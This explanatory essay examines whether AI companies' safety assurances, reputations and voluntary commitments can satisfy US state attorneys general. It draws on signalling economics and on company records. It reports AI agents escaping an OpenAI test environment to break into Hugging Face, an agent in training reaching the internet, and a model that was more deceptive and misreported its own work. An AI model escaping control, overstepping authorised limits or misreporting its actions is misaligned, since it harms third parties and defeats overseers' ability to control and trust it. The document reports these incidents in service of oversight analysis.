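# Can a company's reputation for safety satisfy state regulators? Personal assurances and binding duties in AI oversight

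## What a personal assurance is, and which state officials receive it

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States deal with state governments as well as the federal government. A state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can investigate and sue them, and its legislature can pass laws that bind them. When a company's product has done harm, or the company needs an official's consent, its executives often give the official a personal assurance. In a personal assurance, an executive or director says that they or the company care about safety, or will act safely, without taking on a legal duty.

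Suppose the chief executive of an AI company meets an attorney general and convinces her that the company is sincerely committed to fixing a danger her office has raised. She may believe it and wait, ask for details and dates, or withhold a consent the company needs until it puts the commitment in writing. If the executive also gave a false description of how the company tests its products, the attorney general may have a case under consumer protection law. The assurance of sincerity alone gives her no grounds to sue, because the executive has not promised any particular act.

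### The origin of "authentically committed"

One such phrase, "authentically committed", came from a regulator rather than a company. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, used it to describe Sam Altman, the chief executive of San Francisco-based OpenAI, when speaking to Bloomberg News on 23 September 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms*, 2025).

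In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a Californian high school student who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated him and helped him plan his death. Bonta met Altman and other senior executives the following month. "They put some of their top people in a room with us," he said in the interview, which Insurance Journal (2025) carried at greater length. He said of Altman, "I felt he was authentically committed to addressing the challenges that we flagged."

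The phrase describes an impression one official formed in talks with the company, and it concerns the safety of children who use a chatbot. It is not a finding about OpenAI's conduct and does not cover the wider risks of advanced AI. Bonta did not treat his impression as settling much. In the same interview, he noted that OpenAI had an incentive beyond user safety to make its changes. The company, which began as a nonprofit, wanted to restructure, and Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, were reviewing the plan. He added that OpenAI needed to analyse how Raine's death had come about and should verify its users' ages.

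### Four things an assurance may claim

Earlier that September, Bonta and Jennings had written to OpenAI's board that the company and its industry were "not where they need to be" on safety. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, replied that the company was "fully committed to addressing the Attorneys General's concerns" and that safety was its highest priority, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about 'serious concerns' with ChatGPT's safety* (2025). Both statements are claims about the company's motives, which outsiders cannot check directly.

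Altman made a similar claim a year later, on 15 September 2026, at a conference held by the software company Salesforce. "The world should trust we are going to do the right thing," he said, in a passage that Financial Express' *'Trust us'* reported, and he gave as a reason that people in the industry "feel the magnitude of this". In the same conversation, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI's Sam Altman 'confident' industry can police AI safety* recounted, he said that he was "very confident" in the ability of his company and his industry to develop AI safely. That second remark is about competence. (He made both to a conference audience and not to a state official, though Bonta's office was by then investigating his company.)

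An entirely sincere executive can run a company that does not know how to control its own product. This distinction between motive and competence became practical in July 2026, when AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from an OpenAI testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 3 August the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) wrote to Altman about OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products". They did not have to decide which it was, because the danger to their residents was the same, but the difference matters more when choosing a remedy. A penalty may persuade an unwilling company to change, but it does little for one that is unable, and it makes more sense to demand that such a company stop until it has learned how. The coalition made roughly that demand, according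 to the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), asking OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to the hack until it could show that it was able to run them in a controlled way.

Claims about future conduct vary widely in how much they commit the company to. When a coalition of attorneys general opened an investigation in June 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company took their concerns seriously and intended "to engage constructively with their offices", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). In November, on the day California sued over the Hugging Face attack, a spokesperson wrote, "We take misalignment seriously" (misalignment is behaviour by an AI system that departs from its developer's instructions or goals). He added that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to, according to KSL's *California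 sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Bonta's office complained that OpenAI had left its "detailed questions" about such incidents unanswered, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). The promise to engage constructively is too vague to settle this dispute. Parental controls, which OpenAI announced after the Raine suit, are easier to judge because a parent either can or cannot switch them on.

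The last kind of claim concerns present fact, and officials can do the most with it. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests "under strict control and with constant oversight". The office also alleges that for weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had got out, and that by the company's own account it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI disputes the office's portrayal. Officials could use monitoring logs, staff rotas and internal messages to check whether anyone was watching, but they have no comparable record for checking whether anyone cared.

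Some statements are worded as historical facts but describe motives. In a letter to Bonta of 15 May 2025 defending its restructuring, OpenAI (2025) stated that it "was, and has remained, committed to its mission". OpenAI was claiming to have held the same motive for ten years. An official who wants to test that claim has to infer the motive from what the company did in those years.

A company's reputation for safety is what outsiders expect of its safety conduct, based on its statements and actions. A reputation is not any particular person's statement, so an official cannot hold anyone to its words, but it can still figure in a lawsuit. When eight states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in October 2026, Raúl Labrador, the attorney general of Idaho, argued that the company had misled the public into thinking it "a responsible actor", and that the resulting trust had brought it users, personal data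 and revenue. Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* quotes the passage. On this theory, the company gained its good reputation by deception, which makes the reputation part of the injury. A reputation for caution does not prevent official scrutiny either. Shortly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down for the sake of safety, TheWrap's *Rob Bonta* quoted Bonta as saying that his office was looking "very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

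### From spoken word to statute

Nobody can enforce a spoken assurance as such. A published safety framework, a developer's written account of how it assesses severe risks and what it will do about them, is stronger because outsiders can compare the company's conduct with the text. If the framework names particular acts, it contains a voluntary commitment, which is a promise of specific conduct that no law or contract obliges the company to keep. The company can also change the framework without anyone's consent, unless a statute gives an official some say.

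Altman's written statement of September 2026 illustrates this. According to The Free Press Journal's summary, he wrote that frameworks such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had served their purpose but dealt mainly with the release of finished models, and that the industry should now turn to safety during development. He said OpenAI had begun to write "safety cases", explicit arguments that a step is safe enough, before training runs that it expected to make a model markedly more capable. He may well be right about where the danger lies, and he also welcomed the idea of independent auditors, but OpenAI itself judged its earlier instrument out of date and chose the new one.

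A signed pledge adds another party, which can at least object or end its cooperation if the company goes back on it. In August 2025 OpenAI (2025) wrote to California that it had announced its intent to sign the European Union's code of practice for AI models, and that it had formally committed to work with a US federal centre on evaluations of its models' national security capabilities. California is not a party to either undertaking and gains no right to enforce them. OpenAI cited them as grounds for the state to hold back, recommending that California avoid requirements that duplicated or conflicted with rules elsewhere.

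A negotiated agreement gives the state official something enforceable for the first time. It can create a binding obligation, which is a duty in a statute, an order or an enforceable agreement, with a legal consequence for breach. OpenAI's restructuring ended this way in October 2025, with a memorandum of understanding with California and a "Statement of No Objection" from Delaware. Critics at Not For Private Gain (2026) count 20 concessions in the two documents. An attorney general can enforce such an agreement on the terms it provides, but can get one only from a company that wants something from the office. OpenAI wanted the two offices not to oppose its restructuring, and a company with no such need has little reason to sign.

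A statute binds every company it covers, even if the company never consented and its executives never gave an assurance. The officials named in the statute enforce it through the courts.

### Which officials, with which powers

Attorneys general hold most of the relevant powers. Bonta and Jennings had leverage over OpenAI because they supervise charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with headquarters in California. Singer, Stempson and colleagues (2025) report in *Too Much Chatter?* that the two offices therefore told the board its plan was "subject to review" to protect the nonprofit's mission and its beneficiaries. A group of petitioners who wanted Bonta to act against the company trace his duty to protect charitable assets to both common law and California statute, in a document that the San Francisco Foundation hosts. In a letter excerpted in MLex's *OpenAI warned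 over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025), the two attorneys general wrote that OpenAI's charitable mission already mandated safe deployment of AI, and that this "will be required and enforced by our respective offices". They were treating a founding statement of intentions as a source of legal duty. The argument is available only against a company with a charity in its structure, which most technology companies lack.

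Consumer protection law reaches much further and covers any business that deceives the public or treats it unfairly. Florida used it on 1 June 2026 to sue five OpenAI entities, along with claims such as negligence and public nuisance, and asked for civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office also sued Altman, seeking to hold him personally liable for what it calls reckless and willful conduct as founder and chief executive. An executive who personally vouches for a company may therefore face a personal claim, though Florida's theory rests on what Altman did rather than how sincere he sounded. California's suit of November 2026 seeks money and a court order that OpenAI stop breaking the law and test and develop its models safely, according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

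Before suing, an attorney general can issue an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony that requires no prior finding of wrongdoing. Bonta served one on OpenAI at the end of September 2026, as his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). This may be the most useful power for judging assurances, because it lets the official, rather than an executive in a meeting, choose what information to cover, and the company must produce it or contest the demand in court. The official still needs staff who can understand what the company produces. Early in 2026 Bonta told Reuters that his office would build its own AI expertise through a dedicated oversight programme, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*.

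Much of the communication between attorneys general and AI companies involves no formal power. In early 2026 xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, met a group of attorneys general to explain how it was preventing and removing nonconsensual sexual images. The officials said they appreciated the meeting, and 35 of them then wrote to ask exactly how the company would stop new images, delete old ones and report the users responsible. A law firm's note, Mondaq's *35 State AGs Don't Grok XAI, Issue Letter Of Concern*, observes that most of these states had announced no investigation and were relying on "the power of the pen and press". California, which did not join the letter, had opened an investigation, and Bonta demanded that xAI stop, as his office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*.

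State AI laws also give roles to a few other agencies. California's 2025 law requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. The attorneys general remain mainly responsible for suing over violations.

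Legislatures also receive assurances, but they write rules and do not supervise companies. An executive who reassures an attorney general hopes to affect how she uses powers she already has, while one who reassures a legislator usually hopes to affect whether a rule is adopted. After the vote, the legislator has no direct way to hold the executive to the assurance. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed AB 1064, a bill that would have required safeguards for minors who use AI companion chatbots. Less than a day later, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. The announcement concerned adults, so it did not strictly contradict anything OpenAI had said about children. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the bill's author, saw it as proof that AI companies "will always choose profits over children's lives". She had no power to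 stop the change, and she responded with a press release, *OpenAI Announces "Erotica" for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025).

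## How much an assurance can tell a regulator

When an executive tells an attorney general that the company is committed to safety, how much weight she should give the assurance depends on how likely a company that didn't mean it would be to say the same thing. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, mostly between employers and job applicants, and much of what they found also applies to regulators.

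### Cheap talk

A statement is cheap talk if it is as easy to make when false as when true. Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin argue in their survey *Cheap Talk* (1996) that such statements can still be informative. In one of their examples, an employer must give a worker either a demanding job or an easy one without knowing how able she is. If able workers prefer the demanding job and less able workers prefer the easy one, the employer can just ask her, because she gains nothing by lying. If everyone wants the demanding job, perhaps because it pays more, everyone will claim to be able and the employer learns nothing.

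In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed cases in which the two sides' interests partly align. In a regulatory version of their standard example, a product's safety is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the company knows it. The regulator wants to set her leniency equal to that number, but the company always wants leniency to be higher by a fixed amount, b. The regulator cannot rely on exact reports, because if she believed them, the company would add b to each one.

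Rough reports can still be credible if b is small. With b at 0.1, the company can credibly convey only whether safety lies above or below 0.3. A regulator who believes "below" sets leniency at 0.15, the middle of that range, and one who believes "above" sets it at 0.65. A company whose product sits exactly at 0.3 wants leniency of 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so it has no preference between the two reports. Every other company does better by reporting truthfully. Once b reaches 0.25, even this rough report is no longer credible, and the regulator should ignore whatever the company tells her.

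Nobody can measure b for a real company, but the direction of the result is still useful: the more a company gains from leniency regardless of the truth, the less its words can convey. An executive who needs an official's consent, or hopes to avoid a lawsuit, wants the official to believe the company is committed to safety whether or not it is. Their interests may coincide on narrower matters. A company that wants help catching criminals who misuse its product has good reason to describe the misuse accurately, and the official has good reason to listen.

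### Acts that cost something

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how people can show through an act what they cannot show through words alone. In his example, some workers produce 1 unit and others 2, and employers cannot tell them apart. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 in money and effort, and the more productive workers half that. If employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, studying raises a worker's pay by 1. It costs the more productive workers 0.75, so they study, but it would cost the less productive workers 1.5, so they do not. Employers can then tell the two groups apart, even if the education taught nobody anything.

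The education separated the two groups because it cost them different amounts. If it had cost both groups 0.75, both would have bought it. A costly signal is therefore an act that is easier for a sincere company than for an insincere one. Delaying a profitable release costs either kind of company the same revenue, but only the sincere company values the resulting lower risk of harming people.

An example with invented figures shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a regulator thinks that 60% of companies are sincere about safety. She thinks 95% of sincere companies and 90% of insincere ones will declare their commitment to it. She also thinks 50% of sincere companies but only 10% of insincere ones would delay a profitable release on safety grounds. Out of 100 companies, she should expect the following:

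| What the regulator observes | Sincere companies | Insincere companies | Chance that the company is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| It declares its commitment | 57 | 36 | 61% |
| It makes no declaration | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| It delays a profitable release | 30 | 4 | 88% |
| It releases on schedule | 30 | 36 | 45% |

Hearing the declaration raises her confidence that the company is sincere from 60% to about 61%, while seeing the delay raises it to about 88%. The delay has a larger effect because sincere companies are five times as likely as insincere ones to delay, but only slightly more likely to make the declaration. She would learn more from silence than from the declaration, which may be why so few executives stay silent.

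She should trust the 10% figure least. It is how often a company that does not care about safety would delay anyway, which depends on what else the company might gain by delaying. If insincere companies delayed 40% of the time because investors or politicians rewarded them for it, the same delay would raise her estimate only to about 65%.

### When keeping a promise pays

A regulator also wants to know whether a company will do what it has said it will do. For a company that cares only about money, the rule is a version of the one that Gary Becker applied to crime in 1968. Keeping a promise pays when

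C < p × F + R

where C is the cost of keeping it, p the chance that someone detects a breach, F the penalty for a detected breach, and R the loss of reputation that the company should expect from breaking its word.

A company might make a promise that costs $50 million to keep, when breaking it carries a 20% chance of detection and a fine of $1 million, the maximum per violation under California's 2025 law for frontier developers. The expected fine is $200,000, so the company keeps the promise only if it expects the damage to its reputation to cost more than $49.8 million in lost customers, staff and goodwill.

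That figure is an average over cases where the company is caught and cases where it is not. If its reputation suffers only when it is caught, the loss in those cases has to exceed $249 million. If better monitoring raised the chance of detection to 80%, a loss of $61.5 million would be enough. With fines this small, better monitoring therefore deters the company more through the risk to its reputation than through the risk of a fine.

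For a sincere company, the right-hand side also includes the value it places on keeping its word and on not hurting anyone. If that value is large enough, the company will keep the promise even when nobody is watching. An attorney general who trusts an executive's sincerity is hoping for this, but she may not get it, for several reasons.

### Why sincerity does not settle conduct

An assurance that rests on a company's leaders can lose its value when they leave. In 2019 OpenAI declined to release the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it thought the model too dangerous. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, notes that Dario Amodei led the research team that built it. By 2021 he was running a competitor, Anthropic, and an official who had been reassured by his presence at OpenAI would have needed a new reason to trust the company. Nolan (2026), in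 *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers have recently broken with Anthropic too, some of them arguing that it has pushed the industry closer to AI systems that build their own successors.

Rivals make a promise harder to keep, often after the company has made it. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom" that makes AI's risks more acute. A six-month delay that looked manageable when a company led the field may look ruinous once a competitor has caught up, even to an executive whose feelings about safety have not changed.

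The executive who gives the assurance may also lack final authority. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but within a week he was back and most of the directors who had voted against him were gone. An official relying on either Altman or the board would have seen that side overruled during that week. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. That allows its board to support a cautious chief executive, but does not oblige it to agree with him about what caution requires.

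Sincere people also misjudge risk. OpenAI launched its flagship model in September 2026 and, in *GPT-6 Astra*, called it "our most aligned model". Prompted by the Hugging Face break-in, the company had built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran different tests and found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both results can be correct, since a model may behave well in one setting and badly in another. OpenAI may have fully believed what it wrote, but an official who relied on that belief would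 have been wrong about how the model behaved in the institute's simulations.

### The case for weighing character

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite make the best case for still considering a company's character in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They argue that companies have mixed motives and that how a regulator treats them affects which ones they act on. An inspector who begins with punishment offends managers who would have cooperated, and teaches them to hide information and fight every order. She also spends money on cases that a conversation could have settled. But if she only ever persuades, calculating companies will exploit her.

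They recommend that a regulator start with persuasion and escalate when it fails, through warnings and civil penalties to criminal charges and, at the extreme, revoking the company's licence. They draw these steps as a pyramid, with persuasion as the broad base because most cases should end there. A company that corrects its conduct can expect the regulator to return to milder measures.

Under this approach, an official can use her impression of an executive to decide where to begin and how long to wait before going further. She does not need to be certain, because she can correct misplaced trust at the next step. If 60 of every 100 companies are sincere, as in the example above, beginning with punishment would be a mistake more often than not.

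The approach depends on a credible threat, as Ayres and Braithwaite themselves insist. Persuasion works because both sides know that the regulator can turn to tougher measures if persuasion fails. In Bonta's talks with Altman, the pending restructuring supplied that threat, so Bonta could think well of Altman without having to rely on that judgment.

Without leverage of that kind, the approach works less well with AI companies. The official has to notice when a company stops cooperating, and if she detects only one breach in five, she will go on treating an offender as a partner. She also needs sanctions that a company would want to avoid. A $1 million fine is less than a millionth of the $1.25 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was raising money in November 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). An attorney general has no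 licence to revoke, and the next step after a fine is a lawsuit, which is slow and uncertain, so a company may reasonably doubt that she will go beyond the fine.

Escalation also assumes that the state can tolerate the first breach and respond to it afterwards. That is reasonable for a late report or a missing document, but not for a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon. In that case, an official would want some of the stronger measures in place before she starts persuading.

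### OpenAI holds back a model

In the autumn of 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic took steps that looked like costly signals. On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

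The decision is some evidence that OpenAI cares about safety, since it gave up a planned launch and admitted to an embarrassing result the day before its developer conference. That evidence is weaker if a company indifferent to safety would have done the same, and it might have. Customers do not want an assistant that misreports its own work, so OpenAI also had commercial grounds for holding the model back. The sacrifice was also small. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models in the same family the week before, and that a spokesperson said others would follow soon. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, so customers who had expected an upgrade in October got one between two and a half and seven weeks late.

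Regulators can also learn little from the shelving about the danger that had most alarmed state officials, because the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, before any release. Jain said the company also wanted its models to be safe during development, but she claimed "an extremely high bar" only for models shipped to users.

OpenAI's pause in training is more relevant to that danger. On 20 September an agent in training, which was supposed to have no internet access, found a way to reach a public chatbot. According to Mint, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had further precautions in place. By mid-November it had resumed training, Bloomberg reported, after cutting off the models' internet access. Stopping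 this work was probably a bigger sacrifice for OpenAI than dropping one upgrade. But it acted after an incident and under heavy pressure, including the August demand from 15 attorneys general. Even a company that cared nothing for safety might have paused then, so the pause is better evidence that pressure works than that OpenAI is sincere.

### Anthropic delays a training run

No incident, or credible concern about one, prompted Anthropic's delay, according to Amodei (2026). His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, set out principles for AI legislation and described steps the company was already taking. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduced the central paragraph on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Pretraining is the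 long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data. The company wanted the time to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

He also said that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to Nolan. He said the company had postponed the general release of some advanced models and restricted internal use of another while testing continued, and that it would extend the training delay if its progress by January was unsatisfactory, as IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports. It would also try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained frontier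 model to help develop more powerful ones.

The transfer of staff may be the most informative part of all this. A company can announce a delay it would have needed anyway, but taking more than 100 people off the teams that build its models slows those teams whether or not anyone outside is paying attention. The company could move them back later, but that would cause disruption.

The six weeks are harder to judge because outsiders never saw the original schedule. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to the next stage of work on them, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside would blow the whistle. That may be true, but an official would be relying on a stranger to take a large risk.

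Tech Trenches, a newsletter that is scathing about the essay, supplies what may be the best evidence that the delay is real. It reports that the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, ahead of its stock market listing, already disclosed among the risks to investors that the company had chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face legal claims, so the information is more credible there than in an essay, where a false statement would have had much milder consequences for Anthropic. The newsletter concludes that Anthropic did move something, but objects that the company alone controls the dates and decides when its safety work is good enough.

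Anthropic had made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In his November essay, he claims more generally that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes does not, and at other times is forced by circumstances in ways that are not obvious. A regulator should disregard the forced choices, because either kind of company would have made them.

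### The rival reading

Many observers think these acts serve the companies' financial and political interests. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) described this view in late September, citing the approaching midterm elections and expected stock listings. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said the large companies were building "a wall or a moat" and giving safety as the reason, because investors and suppliers prefer the firm that looks safest and smaller competitors cannot keep up. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the federal centre that tests AI models, observed that the companies were proposing to choose their own evaluators rather than asking for more government oversight. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its training pause.

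The dates give this reading some support. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, in a listing that raised $81 billion, the largest on record according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The essay followed 11 days later, and the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. But a company would publish a lot around a valuable listing whatever its motives, and the election explanation fits September better than it fits an essay that appeared four weeks after the vote. The theory also fits OpenAI poorly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman said in September the company would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. That may not be his only reason, but a company using safety talk to sell shares would be unlikely to postpone the sale.

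Berkowitz also reports that in the same month David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he said, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to bend regulation to their own advantage. By that test, Anthropic's delay counts in its favour. But a company that only wants to look sincere can also see what a public test requires, and a six-week delay may be an easy way to pass.

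In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to grant for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine. But he does not think Amodei should set the pace, and he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list its shares when Amodei proposed to slow everyone down. This objection is probably more useful to a regulator than doubts about Amodei's sincerity, because she can act on it without settling what he feels.

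If investors reward a delay by bidding up the company's share price, the delay costs the company little or nothing, and insincere companies will delay as well. The regulator's estimate then rises only to about 65%. But the same reward increases R in the rule for keeping promises, because a company whose investors value caution stands to lose more by abandoning it. The regulator would therefore have less reason to think Anthropic sincere but more reason to expect it to keep delaying.

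One morning's trading is weak evidence for either conclusion. Tech Trenches notes that the index compiler MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which obliged index funds to buy the shares, so nobody can say how much of the rise the essay caused. Investors may feel differently if the delay lasts past January and a rival is selling a better model.

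## Whether AI companies have kept their voluntary commitments

An attorney general who cannot tell whether an executive is sincere can still look at what the company did after its earlier promises. AI companies have made many voluntary commitments since 2023, but how much she can learn from their record depends largely on how precisely they worded those commitments.

### The White House commitments of 2023

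In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024.

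Because the commitments did not define success, the researchers divided the eight into 30 indicators, each taken from the original wording. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its public documents showed that it had done what the passage described, and 0 otherwise. For the commitment on societal risks, for instance, the four indicators were whether the company empowered its trust and safety teams, advanced safety research, advanced privacy and protected children. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. They attributed much of the disagreement to the vagueness of the commitments.

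The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta both scored 67%, and nobody else did better than IBM's 53%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more:

| Commitment | What the researchers looked for | Average score |
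|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | Ways to identify audio and images made by AI | 92% |
| Public reporting | Published capabilities, limitations, risks and test results | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Work on safety, privacy and child protection | 55% |
| Information sharing | Exchange of risk information with companies and government | 53% |
| Red-teaming | Deliberate attempts, by staff and outsiders, to make a model misbehave | 35% |
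| Society's greatest challenges | Support for beneficial research, training and public understanding | 35% |
| Third-party reporting | Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | Secure storage, restricted access and detection of insider threats | 23% |

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, whether the average is 23% or the 17% given in the abstract, and at least ten of them scored zero. The two averages apparently differ because the researchers counted Palantir as meeting all three indicators in one place and none in another. The 92% for watermarking is less impressive than it looks, because half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images and so had nothing to watermark.

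The study's main limitation is that it measures public disclosure, not private conduct. Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published, excluding press reports, leaks and outside analysis. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company that guards its model weights well but keeps its methods secret to avoid helping thieves might score zero for weight security.

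The scores can also be too high, since a company can earn a point by describing a practice that it follows badly. The researchers rejected some claims. Salesforce got no point for its programme of rewards for reporting security flaws because it did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. But the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other conduct contradicted it. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

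A state official should therefore not treat these scores as safety grades. OpenAI ranked first on evidence from 2023 and 2024, and in July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face. The study was not designed to measure whether a company could control such agents, so the break-in does not prove the scores wrong. But it does show that officials can learn little from a good disclosure record about a danger that the original promises did not cover in detail.

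The first seven companies' promises also applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so a company that never built such a model could not have broken them.

### Safety frameworks after the Seoul summit

Sixteen companies from several countries made a promise that was easier to check when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to state what level of severe risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. If the company could not keep a model below that level, it was not to develop or deploy it.

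In the March 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, listed 12 companies that had published frameworks. Ten were among the original 16 signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published theirs before the Seoul summit, and the South Korean company Naver published its framework a few weeks after it. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, around the time of the deadline.

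The tenth company, xAI, published a draft that month. The draft covered only future models, and xAI said it would revise it within three months but took about six. METR's list did not include the other six signatories: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

Nine of the 16 companies kept their promise to publish a framework, or ten if a draft counts. An official could check this in an afternoon, because the companies had promised a specific document by a specific date. Judging whether the frameworks were any good would take much longer, because each company chose its own thresholds.

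### Promises that changed after the companies made them

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this work over four years.

Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that Leike said the company had not kept its commitment, and that Altman later reaffirmed a pledge to devote at least 20% of its computing resources to safety. In a letter to US senators that summer, OpenAI said it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company, not only one team.

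The first version of OpenAI's commitment covered 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. If its computing power then grew tenfold, that amount would be only 2% of the new total. The second version has no such date, so it may commit OpenAI to much more computing power. But "safety" can include filtering a chatbot's answers as well as research on controlling future systems, so OpenAI could meet the second version without doing much of the research it had originally promised to support. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI has met either version without accounts of how it divides its computing power. The four-year period in the first version does not end until July 2027, so OpenAI could in principle still meet it.

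In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind from a major developer. It contained the company's best-known promise, which was to pause training more capable models, or delay releasing them, whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

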